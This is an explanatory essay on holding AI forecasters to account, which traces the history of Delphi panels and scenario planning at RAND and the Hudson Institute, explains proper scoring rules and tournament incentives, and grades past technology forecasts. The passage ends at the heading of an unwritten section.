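# Accountability in AI forecasting compared with postwar futurology

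## Postwar futurology and what it means to hold a forecaster to account

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. A predecessor is futures studies, or futurology, the organised study of possible futures that grew up after 1945, first in American research institutes and soon in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. Critics of futurology say that its members published many forecasts and seldom checked how they turned out. AI forecasting now raises the same question of whether anyone checks forecasts against events, and whether forecasters gain or lose anything by the result.

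### The futurists and their clients

Postwar futurology began with government money. Alfred Oxenfeldt's *Futurism* (1973), a survey for the US Office of Naval Research, traced the field to work for the Defense and State Departments soon after the Second World War. Many leading futurists began at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company set up together. Christian Dayé's *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (2020) explains why officials wanted such people. The atomic bomb had made generals' experience a poor guide, and scientists could claim a place beside them. Extending past statistics into the future also looked inadequate, because data were scarce and one unexpected decision could change the whole picture. RAND's researchers therefore used expert judgement as their raw material. Dayé points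 out that this was circular, because officials asked experts for a way to know the future and the experts' method was to ask experts.

Olaf Helmer, a mathematician and logician at RAND, developed the Delphi method with his colleague Norman Dalkey around 1950. Theodore Gordon, a consultant, joined him for a larger Delphi study, and their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) made the method internationally known. Helmer co-founded the Institute for the Future in 1968. Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist, left RAND in 1961, co-founded the Hudson Institute and became known for his scenarios. In France, the political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel ran Futuribles, a project with Ford Foundation money that collected specialists' essays on possible developments and had published 83 of them by 1965.

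Their clients were governments and large companies. The Institute for the Future's early reports include four volumes on employee benefits for the chemicals company DuPont, one of them a Delphi study, and a report on forecasting methods for Connecticut. Friedman, Overholt and colleagues at the Hudson Institute wrote *Domestic and World Trends (1980-2000) Affecting the Future of Aviation* (1975) for NASA. Shell, ARCO and DuPont used a version of scenario planning from the research institute SRI, according to SRI's *Scenario planning*.

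### Delphi panels and scenarios

A Delphi panel gathers opinions from experts who never meet and don't know who said what. In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) illustrated the method with a panel that estimated the year in which a machine would become available that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, where "understand" meant only that it could respond to the printed questions. The first answers ran as late as 2100. In the second round, the organisers sent everyone the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers) and asked them to reconsider. Anyone whose new answer fell outside that range had to give a reason. In the third round, the panel read those reasons and answered again, and anyone still outside the range had to explain why the opposing arguments had not persuaded them. In the fourth round, the panel read these criticisms and gave final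 answers. The final median was 1990, much earlier than the first, with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2000.

Helmer presumed that convincing arguments had moved the panel. He also noted that people without strong convictions drifted towards the median, since only the outliers had to justify their answers. So a narrow final range may mean that the experts learned from one another, or that they got tired of writing explanations.

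Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, leaned towards the less flattering reading. He cited an experiment from the 1930s in which 246 people estimated the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. When they had no information, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 100,000 to a million. The experimenter then gave them past figures that were five times too large, and three-quarters of the new estimates fell between 150,000 and 200,000. The true figure was about 35,000. The experiment shows how easily guesses converge when people are given figures, even false ones, though a Delphi panel's own median is less misleading feedback than a falsified statistic. Sackman also timed himself as a panellist in a Delphi study for Bell Canada. He answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and told the director he had no confidence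 in his answers.

A scenario is a looser method, a detailed account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. The word comes from the plot summaries of plays and films. In Oxenfeldt's description, the writer sets out the starting conditions, assumes a policy or an action by a rival government, and works out what would follow. Kahn used scenarios to show the Air Force that there were several paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and that some led to much less bad outcomes than others. Millett (2014) recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn insisted his scenarios were hypothetical and therefore attached no probabilities to them.

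### Forecasting and predicting

Most futurists would have objected to the word "prediction". They said that they forecast, and they meant various things by it.

Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, distinguished forecasts, which came with a probability, from predictions, which didn't. Ten years earlier he had written of "a multitude of possible futures", whose probabilities people could estimate and to some extent change. De Jouvenel stood further from prediction. According to the RAND summary of *Futuribles* (DeJouvenel, 1965), he denied that there can be a science of the future but accepted that there are rigorous ways of thinking about it. His title combines "futures" and "possible". Dayé (2021), in *The Cultural Embedding of Foreknowledge in Modern Society*, describes the task he had in mind as laying out the possible consequences of present choices so that decision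 makers could judge which they wanted. The historian Jenny Andersson (2018), in *The Future of the World*, finds this division throughout the field, between futurists who treated the future as the product of law-like developments and those who treated it as something people imagine and then make.

(Dayé's own definitions differ again. In his history of RAND a prediction rests only on the authority of the person who makes it, while a forecast rests on evidence. By that standard the famous Delphi study of 1963–64 dealt in predictions, whatever Helmer would have said.)

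A futurist could easily conclude from this that scoring forecasts misses the point. Someone who maps several possible futures hasn't said which one will happen, so no outcome contradicts the map. Many forecasts were also warnings. Oxenfeldt wrote that a major purpose of the field was to prevent many of the events it forecast. If a forecast of famine leads a government to store grain, and this prevents the famine, the forecast will look wrong even though it served its purpose. By his account, futurists would also forecast when they were almost certain to be wrong, because they thought the issue too important to ignore.

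These arguments exempt fewer forecasts from checking than they seem to. Helmer's kind of forecast is easy to score. If he gives a 60% probability to each of a hundred events, about sixty should occur, and anyone can count how many did. Forecasters call this agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration. A warning can be stated conditionally ("if the government stores no grain, there will be a famine by such a year"), and then it can be checked whenever the condition holds. Helmer thought planners needed conditional forecasts at least as much as unconditional ones.

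Kahn's scenarios can't be judged as failed predictions, because he said they weren't predictions. For the same reason, he could take no credit for foresight if one of them came true, and nobody could tell from them which danger to prepare for first. This defense also works only if readers remember the disclaimer. One of Kahn's standard types was the "surprise-free" scenario, which extended current trends, and later futurists complained that people took it for a prediction and based decisions on it.

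### The charge against the field

Critics usually say that futurists seldom checked their forecasts and lost credibility as a result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner are the best-known recent critics of unscored forecasting, though they criticize expert forecasters in general. Criticism of the postwar futurists in particular is older, and some of it comes from within the field.

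Sackman had looked at about 150 Delphi studies. His main complaint was that most of their questions had no answer that an observer could verify. For example, the date when "mass information utilities" become commonplace could be the sixteenth century if the term means printed books, the early 1920s if it means radio, or perhaps the 1980s if it means two-way computer services in the home. He added that anonymity left nobody responsible, because each panellist could blame the others, the director could say he was only reporting what the group thought, and the client could deny any involvement. He found almost no critical literature on the method and recommended that companies and governments drop it until someone had validated it experimentally. He acknowledged that he had not surveyed the applications systematically, and that his work suggested but did not prove that most Delphi results were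 unreliable.

Oxenfeldt, who was more sympathetic to futurists, made the same observation. He wrote that many people judged the field by its accuracy, but that futurists "reject that standard altogether". His impression was that a large majority of their forecasts were loose statements about enormous expansions in something, without amounts or dates. He noted that nobody had studied a representative sample.

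Some postwar forecasts were checked against what happened, though these cases suggest that such checks were rare and mostly done by the people who made the forecasts. A RAND study of expert prediction from around 1950, which Dayé treats as a precursor of Delphi, reported how often different groups had been right. In November 1965, twenty members of a business faculty in Los Angeles forecast ten economic indices for the last quarter of that year and for the whole of 1966. Helmer compared their forecasts with the actual figures to see whether people who rated themselves most competent on an index did better than the full panel. The median forecast of the self-rated experts was closer to the truth in roughly two-thirds of the twenty cases. Helmer also reported that the Institute for the Future had gone back to some old Delphi forecasts and found that about 60% of the events given a 60% probability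 had occurred. This is the right kind of check, but Helmer gives it only one sentence, doesn't say how many events were counted, and was reporting on his own institute's work.

The claim about credibility has weaker support. Helmer admitted in 1977 to "a slight disenchantment" with long-range forecasting, which he attributed to wrong prophecies, especially in economics, and to surprises nobody had foreseen, such as the oil embargo. His account suggests that bad misses did damage, but it provides little evidence about the effect of scoring, because people could notice such misses without published scores.

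Other causes contributed too. Andersson dates the high point of future research to 1964–1973 and says that belief in technocracy was already fading in the later 1960s. Losing that belief would have hurt a science of planning however good its record was. (Dayé's review lists many factual errors in her book but doesn't dispute this part of her account.) Futurists also quarrelled over politics. After a conference in Oslo in 1967, activist futurists wanted to turn forecasting methods into tools for democratic debate, and some of their colleagues rejected the idea.

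The field was still active in 1976, two years after Sackman's report. Stefan Kanfer reported in *Time* that year that at least 400 colleges had courses on the future, the World Future Society had 18,000 members, and Sweden had a futures secretariat reporting to the prime minister. Andersson (2019), in *The Future Factory*, dates the field's retreat to the 1980s and 1990s, when future research moved out of the established social sciences and adapted to a growing market for paid advice.

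None of these accounts compares futurists who kept score with futurists who didn't, so they can't show that the lack of scoring did the harm. The move into consulting instead suggests that clients were willing to pay for unscored forecasts. If such forecasts had reliably ruined the futurists who made them, the practice would have ended on its own.

### Four tests of accountability

A forecaster is accountable when a forecast passes four tests: other people can check it; it states a level of confidence; someone scores it and publishes the score, even when the forecast was wrong; and good and bad scores both have consequences. An invented example shows how a forecast can fail each test.

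Suppose a consultant tells a group of hospitals that AI will soon transform radiology. Nobody can check this, because one hospital will say it has come true when software sorts the queue of scans, and another only when no radiologists are left. Sackman's "mass information utility" has the same problem. The consultant can fix her forecast by predicting that, by 31 December 2030, at least half of the hospitals in the group will be sending out chest X-ray reports that no radiologist has read, as judged by the group's annual audit. That gives her a resolvable question, one with a date and written criteria that a third party can use to determine what happened.

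A forecaster who doesn't say how sure she is can claim afterward that the event was always a long shot if it doesn't occur, or that she never doubted it if it does. Adding a probability, such as 70%, doesn't fully solve this. A single outcome can't show that 70% was the wrong figure, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

She needs a track record for that, meaning all of her resolved forecasts with their scores. She has made forty such forecasts, scattered through slides and letters to clients, and in meetings she brings up the ones that came true. She could fix this by posting each forecast in a dated public list before anyone knows the outcome, and having someone with no stake in the result score the whole list with a standard formula. The scorer should also score a simple baseline, such as "no change", because a forecaster can look impressive by answering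 easy questions. Helmer asked whether forecasts improved on a different baseline, what planners would have guessed for themselves.

Suppose, finally, that the list shows her doing worse than "no change" over forty questions, and the hospitals renew her contract without reading it. Her score then helps nobody. The hospitals could agree beforehand to plan around her probabilities only as long as she beats the baseline, and to give her more business if she beats it by a wide margin. The consequences should be mild, because a forecaster who expects heavy punishment for a miss can go back to claims too vague to score, such as that AI will soon transform radiology.

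Helmer's question about the IQ machine does fairly well on the first test, since it specified a score for the machine to reach and the panellists answered in years. It does worse on the second test than it appears to, because the range from 1985 to 2000 measured how much the panellists disagreed, and a panel can agree closely on a date that none of its members feels sure about. Anonymity also ruled out publishing individual experts' records, so the next client could not have known which of them had been right and whom to ask.

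## How scoring rules work and what they cannot do

The simplest way to score forecasts is to count how many came true. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting whether a tornado would occur in each of 18 districts, usually within an eight-hour period. He was right in 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts. As Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that someone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2%. Finley had correctly forecast a tornado 28 times, missed 23 and raised 72 false alarms. In his 96.6% score, each of those 28 correct forecasts counted the same as each of his 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado.

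Forecasters who choose their own statements can raise their hit rate by adding easy or vague ones. A hit rate also doesn't reflect confidence, so a forecaster who thought an event 51% likely gets the same credit as one who thought it 99% likely.

### Three formulas

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score that does take account of confidence. In the version now usual for yes-or-no questions, p is the probability the forecaster stated, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is

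(p − x)²

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. (The formula in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also adds the squared gap for the "no" side, which doubles every figure.)

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave an event probability p, the score is −ln p if the event occurred and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. A 70% forecast therefore scores 0.36 if the event occurred and 1.20 if it didn't. Anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, remarks that such a penalty is sometimes accurate, because a gambler who stakes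 everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet.

The choice between these two rules matters most for rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%. This error raises the expected Brier score by about 1%, but the expected logarithmic score by about 65%. Brier scores are therefore a poor test of whether forecasters take small risks seriously.

Many forecasts are of a number or a date, and for these there is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The forecaster gives a whole distribution. Write F(y) for the stated probability that the number will turn out to be y or less, and x for the number that actually occurs. The score is

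∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at or above x, and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula works out a Brier score for every possible threshold and adds them all up. Suppose the radiology consultant thinks that the share of hospitals sending out reports no radiologist has read could be anything from 20% to 60%, all equally likely, and it turns out to be 50%. Her score is 5.8 percentage points. A colleague who simply said "40%" gets 10 points, because for a single number the CRPS is just the size of the error.

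### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and considers stating p instead. The Brier score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Differentiating with respect to p gives

−2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q)

This derivative is negative when p is below q, zero when p = q, and positive when p is above q, so p = q gives the lowest expected score. Any other answer raises her expected score by exactly (p − q)². With the logarithmic score, the derivative is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is also zero only at p = q.

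Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Gneiting and Raftery give the standard formal statement in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007). They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. A forecaster who believes the distribution Q expects the reward S(P, Q) from stating P. A rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Any strictly convex function generates a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many.

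A scoring rule can seem fair and still reward exaggeration. Under linear scoring, the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome x, not its square. If a forecaster believes the event has probability q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). When q is above one half, this falls as p rises, so a forecast of 100% gives the lowest expected penalty. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for forecasting 60% and 0.40 for forecasting 100%.

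Gneiting and Raftery classify the hit rate as proper but not strictly proper. If "60%" counts as a plain "yes", a forecaster who believes 60% gets the same score by saying 99%. This result assumes a fixed list of clear questions.

### Five wrong forecasts in a row

Every January for six years, two hypothetical forecasters estimate the chance of a certain breakthrough within the year. The first always says 90% and the second always says 15%. The breakthrough comes only in the sixth year. The table gives their average scores over the first five years and over all six, with two simple strategies for comparison.

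| Stated each year | Brier, five years | Log, five years | Brier, six years | Log, six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.68 | 1.94 |
| 15% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | infinite |

After the sixth year the first forecaster can claim that he saw it coming, but under both rules he still scores far worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time. The chance of five failures in a row was 1 in 100,000 under his probabilities and 44% under the second forecaster's.

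The last row shows why five years without the event are only weak evidence in favor of the forecaster who says "never". She leads until the event happens, then falls behind the 15% forecaster under both rules.

### Skill and calibration

A score means little until it is set beside a baseline. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day gets a Brier score of 0.25. In a town where it rains one day in ten, saying 10% every day earns 0.09. A score of 0.10 is therefore very good in the first town and worse than useless in the second. A skill score makes the correction:

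skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Perfect forecasts score 1, forecasts as accurate as the baseline score 0, and less accurate ones score below 0. The forecaster scores 0.6 in the wet town and −0.11 in the dry one.

In Brier's own example, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and saying 30% each time would have scored 0.42. Measured against that baseline, the forecaster's skill was about 0.55. The baseline is demanding because nobody could have known beforehand that it would rain exactly three times.

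Skill scores are generally improper because they divide by the baseline's score, which depends on what happens. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they don't believe, though for Brier scores this gain becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. Baselines are also hard to set for new technology. Weather services can take theirs from long records, but there is no past frequency to use for an event that has never occurred. The obvious substitute is a forecast of "no change", which is hard to beat until a change occurs.

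Calibration differs from skill. Suppose two forecasters answer the same forty questions, and ten of the events happen. The first gives every event a 25% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from her forecasts which ten to expect. The second gives ten of the events a 70% chance, and seven of them happen. He gives the other thirty a 10% chance, and three of them happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he has separated the likely events from the unlikely ones, so his Brier score is better, at 0.12 compared with her 0.1875.

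The Brier score can be split to show where the difference comes from. Put the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. For group k, let n be the number of forecasts, p the stated probability and f the frequency with which the events happened, and let f̄ be the frequency over all N questions. Then

Brier score = f̄(1 − f̄) + (1/N) Σ n(p − f)² − (1/N) Σ n(f − f̄)²

The first term is the uncertainty in the questions themselves, which no forecaster can change. The second measures miscalibration and is zero for both forecasters here. The third, resolution, measures how well the forecaster told the cases apart, and is zero for her and 0.0675 for him. A third forecaster who sorted the events as he did, but said 100% and 0%, would score 0.15. Overconfidence would make this forecaster's score 0.03 worse than his, but the sorting would still make it better than hers.

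Gneiting and Raftery say forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, where sharp means concentrated on few outcomes. Brier made a similar point in 1950, and his forecasters needed to improve both their sharpness and their calibration. When they gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time. The Institute for the Future tested only calibration when it checked its old Delphi forecasts. A panel could pass that test by giving every event on a list a 60% chance, if 60% of the events happened.

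### Choosing the questions

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on a given question, but they don't stop a forecaster from choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) who wants to improve it should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. With an average of 0.09, she should skip everything between 10% and 90%, even when she knows the exact probability. A forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen her average whatever the outcome. Clients often most want help with these uncertain questions.

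Platforms can instead compare each forecaster with the crowd on the same question, but forecasters can then improve their average by avoiding questions on which the crowd is already nearly right. The safest comparison is between forecasters who have all answered the same questions. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions.

Even a small change to a proper rule can spoil it. Sempere and Lawsen found one in the scoring used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open and weighted it by the share of that time in which the forecaster had taken part. Take a question with a 10% chance of a "yes" within two weeks, and otherwise a "no" after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks are the question's whole life and count fully. If it doesn't,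 they count for only 2/52 of it. The expected penalty for saying p in those two weeks is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²

and this is lowest at about 74%. A forecaster who believed 10% would do best by saying 74%. Many questions about AI have the same form, since they ask whether something will happen by a certain date and close early if it does.

### Prizes and luck

Most forecasting tournaments rank people and reward those at the top. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can give forecasters a reason to exaggerate, using an example with two forecasters and one question. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead would raise her chance of winning to 80%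 by her own estimate, because she would then win if the event happens.

The winner of a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, explained how he had chosen his forecasts for that year's US college basketball tournament. He modelled both the games and what his rivals were likely to submit, then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition that picks its winner by a fixed rule, without using chance, can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better scores give forecasters a better chance of winning. When there are many independent events, they hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 1.

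A bonus for passing a threshold has the same effect as a prize, because it is no longer proportional to the score. Public attention probably works in the same way. If audiences remember whoever called the surprise and forget the failed calls, a bold forecast is worth making even for someone who doubts it. (Paying everyone in proportion to their score isn't a complete cure either. As *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* points out, one has to know a forecaster's attitude to uncertainty before reading the stated probability as a belief.)

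A worse forecaster can also get the better score by luck. Suppose every event in a tournament has a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster knows this while another is always ten points off. MacKay calculates that the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of getting the better score over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. The same arithmetic gives about 26% for the consultant's forty forecasts. MacKay won his department's World Cup forecasting tournament in 2010 by a margin of 0.002. He thinks a margin of about 0.02 would be good evidence of skill, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

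The problem gets worse with many contestants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, in which the contestants' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. The others varied more, and a few happened to err toward what occurred.

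Aldous's result depends on assumptions that real tournaments don't meet. His contestants err independently, while real ones read the same news and tend to be wrong together. When he made even the best contestants inaccurate, the winners came more often from the better end of the field. He also cites evidence against his pessimism: forecasters selected for doing well in one year's tournament stayed accurate in later years. It also takes fewer questions to detect a large difference between forecasters than a small one. Five questions are enough for the man who said 90% to score much worse than the one who said 15%, although they mostly test his judgement of one breakthrough.

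### Answers that come too late

The proof that honesty scores best assumes that forecasters care equally about every outcome of the question. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on the platform CSET-Foretell, who was forecasting whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A "yes" would bring him a lot of points, but a "no" would probably come only after five years, and he wrote that he wouldn't care by then.

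If he ignores the "no", the penalty he expects is q(1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 100% whatever he believes. A researcher close to retirement who gives a probability that human-level AI will arrive within thirty years is in the same position, because a "yes" might come while she is still working but a "no" can't. If she expects either answer to come after her career ends, the scoring rule treats every p as equally good for her, so it gives her no reason to report her honest probability rather than one that gets her invited to speak. Organisers can ask her questions that resolve sooner, but this helps only to the extent that accuracy over a few years predicts accuracy over decades.

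### What the futurists had

Postwar futurists had most of these tools. Brier published his formula fourteen years before Gordon and Helmer's Delphi report, and he cited articles from 1906 and 1920 on probability forecasts of the weather. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the first general description of proper rules to McCarthy in 1956, and credits Savage in 1971 with making them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. The CRPS came later, and the source usually cited for it is Matheson and Winkler's 1976 paper, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. Earlier work had mostly dealt with discrete outcomes, according to the paper's summary. A Delphi panel forecasting dates could have done without the CRPS by giving each decade a probability and scoring the forecasts with Brier's formula, which allows any number of classes.

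RAND was working on scoring by 1970. In *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems*, Thomas Brown (1970) discussed how to reward experts on political, economic and military questions so that they would neither exaggerate nor understate their confidence. He warned that forecasters might not try to maximise their expected score, that they might have conflicts of interest, and that it could take many forecasts to tell accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. Dalkey and Bernice Brown (1971) examined predictions whose answers would soon be known in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*. *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence* (Brown and Shuford, 1973) favoured numerical probabilities partly because people can score them and because they direct attention to events that can be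 confirmed.

RAND also tried scoring in practice. Thirty-one students at UCLA gave probabilities in July 1970 for economic, political and military quantities in December of that year, and Brown (1973), in *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, scored them once the figures were known. The true answers tended to fall in the tails of the students' distributions, so the students had been too confident. Only four of them beat the group's combined forecast. This experiment took five months to produce answers, while Helmer's panel on the IQ machine, whose median was 1990, would have waited more than twenty years.

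## How postwar forecasts turned out when someone checked

Most of the dates in postwar forecasts have now passed, and a few people have checked whether the forecasts came true. The hit rates they found for the best-known forecasts range from 18% to about two-thirds. The rates vary partly because some forecasts were more accurate than others, and partly because the graders disagreed about what vague wording meant and how late an event could happen and still count as a hit.

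### RAND's 1964 panels

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 experts for the study that made Delphi famous, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four rounds of questions, spaced about two months apart, and 14 or 15 members typically replied to each round.

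In the second round, members of the science panel spread their probability for each event over a series of periods, from the mid-1960s to after 2013. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, then reported the median and quartiles of those years. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

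Medians sometimes moved by decades between rounds. The median date for widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities was 2050 in the first round, 2000 in the next and 1983 in the last. The wording and the panel's membership had also changed, so changes of mind may explain only part of the shift. The automation panel's question about machine intelligence changed too. The original question was when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers amounted to "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked when a machine would be able to pass an IQ test, and the median was 1995 and finally 1990, so much of the panel's agreement on this item came from answering an easier question.

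The table grades eight of the automation panel's 25 items. Gordon and Helmer showed most of the dates only as bars on a chart, ordered by median, so some rows give the nearest printed dates on either side of the item instead of its own date.

| Forecast | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shops linked directly to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–1979 | Some shops had such links by the late 1970s |
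| Automated searches of legal information | 1974–1979 | Lexis, a legal search service, opened in 1973 |
| Office automation displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Nothing on this scale |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Not until the 2010s, and then for major languages |
| Widespread automatic decision making in management and national planning | 1979 | Not by then |
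| Widespread use of robots for refuse collection and housework | 1979–1990 | Not by then |
| A machine that scores above 150 on printed IQ tests | 1990 | Machines that could read and answer such tests well came in the 2020s |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | No automated highways, but some cars could keep their distance in traffic |

A fairly generous judge would count the first two as having happened on time. The panel gave each event a 50% chance of happening by its date, so about half of the eight should have happened on time. But if the events were independent, a well-calibrated panel would get two or fewer out of eight about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence against the panel.

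The panel's forecasts look worse at higher confidence levels. Gordon and Helmer also asked three panels for the year by which they were 90% sure each event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. At this ratio, the automation panel would have been 90% sure that grammatical translation would arrive by 1991 at the latest and the IQ machine by about 2011, but neither did.

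The war panel gave probabilities directly. In January 1964 its median was 10% for another major war within ten years and 25% within twenty-five, although another part of the report gives the second figure as 20%. Gordon and Helmer seem to have meant a third world war. None came, so the Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.06, where zero is the best possible score and is what a forecast of no chance of war would have earned. If Vietnam counts as a major war, the panel's scores are 0.81 and 0.56. Either way, two forecasts about the same event are weak evidence of the panel's judgement.

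One panellist objected that publishing a forecast could change the outcome. Gordon and Helmer gave a mathematical answer. Suppose that announcing a probability x changes the true probability to f(x). If f is continuous, then f(x) = x for some x, and a forecaster who announces that figure will still have the right probability after people react, so a warning can affect what people do and still be scored. For example, suppose that war has a 30% chance if nobody forecasts it, and that every ten points of announced probability frighten governments into reducing the chance by five points. Then a forecast of 20% leaves a 20% chance.

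Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable. They admitted that many questions, perhaps a majority, were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for a gradual development. Even so, the study does better on the four tests than its reputation suggests. It gave dates and, for many events, two levels of confidence. But it had no plan for anyone to score the answers, and no one had a reason to act on the scores.

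RAND looked back at the study's predictions in a short article, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), which counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translators among those that came true. It gives no overall score and ignores the predicted dates, so automatic translation counts as a success although it came decades late. Oral contraceptives had been on sale in the United States since 1960, four years before the study came out. The article lists the panel's forecast of 8 billion people by 2100 among the misses, because there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

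She also listed gravity control as a miss and said one panellist had suggested using it to lift enemy troops off the ground. But the science panel's median date for controlling gravity was well after 2030, so that forecast isn't due yet, and the idea about troops was Gordon and Helmer's own speculation about military uses. These errors don't matter much in a light article, but they show why scoring every forecast by the same rules is better than listing hits and misses.

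### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the forecasts independently. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 5 meant the grader wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts received an average grade of 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

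About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, while no other field did better than about 50%. The graders gave their best marks to forecasts of cheap high-capacity communications, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and mining and excavation with nuclear explosives.

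Albright attributes the difference to steady trends. In 1967 computing and communications hardware was already becoming more capable and cheaper, and this continued. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends today. The advice is sensible, but the explanation relies on hindsight. Aircraft had also been getting faster for decades, and anyone who extended that trend from 1967 would have expected far faster passenger travel than there is now. Albright's result doesn't give forecasters a way to tell which trends will last.

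The graders also disagreed with one another, mostly about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit." Satellite broadcasts to homes were easy to judge. The futurist Andy Hines was surprised by the low score and graded all hundred forecasts himself. He found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

How good this result is depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers two readings. Either they expected 90–95 of the hundred innovations to happen, or they thought 90–95 of them each had a good chance, perhaps 65–90%.

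He prefers the first reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the first hundred were more likely than all of these, each must have had a probability above 83%.

With 45 successes, a forecaster who gave every item 90% would have a Brier score of 0.45. The score would be 0.39 at 83% and 0.29 at 65%, which is still worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. So Kahn and Wiener look severely overconfident on either reading if late or partial successes count as failures. If the near misses in Hines's count are allowed, 74 of the hundred succeeded, and a forecast of 83% for each would score 0.20, which makes the overconfidence fairly mild.

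Kahn's usual defence, that his scenarios weren't predictions, is weak here. The book denies trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it gives a numbered list of innovations with a deadline, and betting odds for a second list. That is close to what someone scoring forecasts would ask for.

### An audit of 435 forecasts

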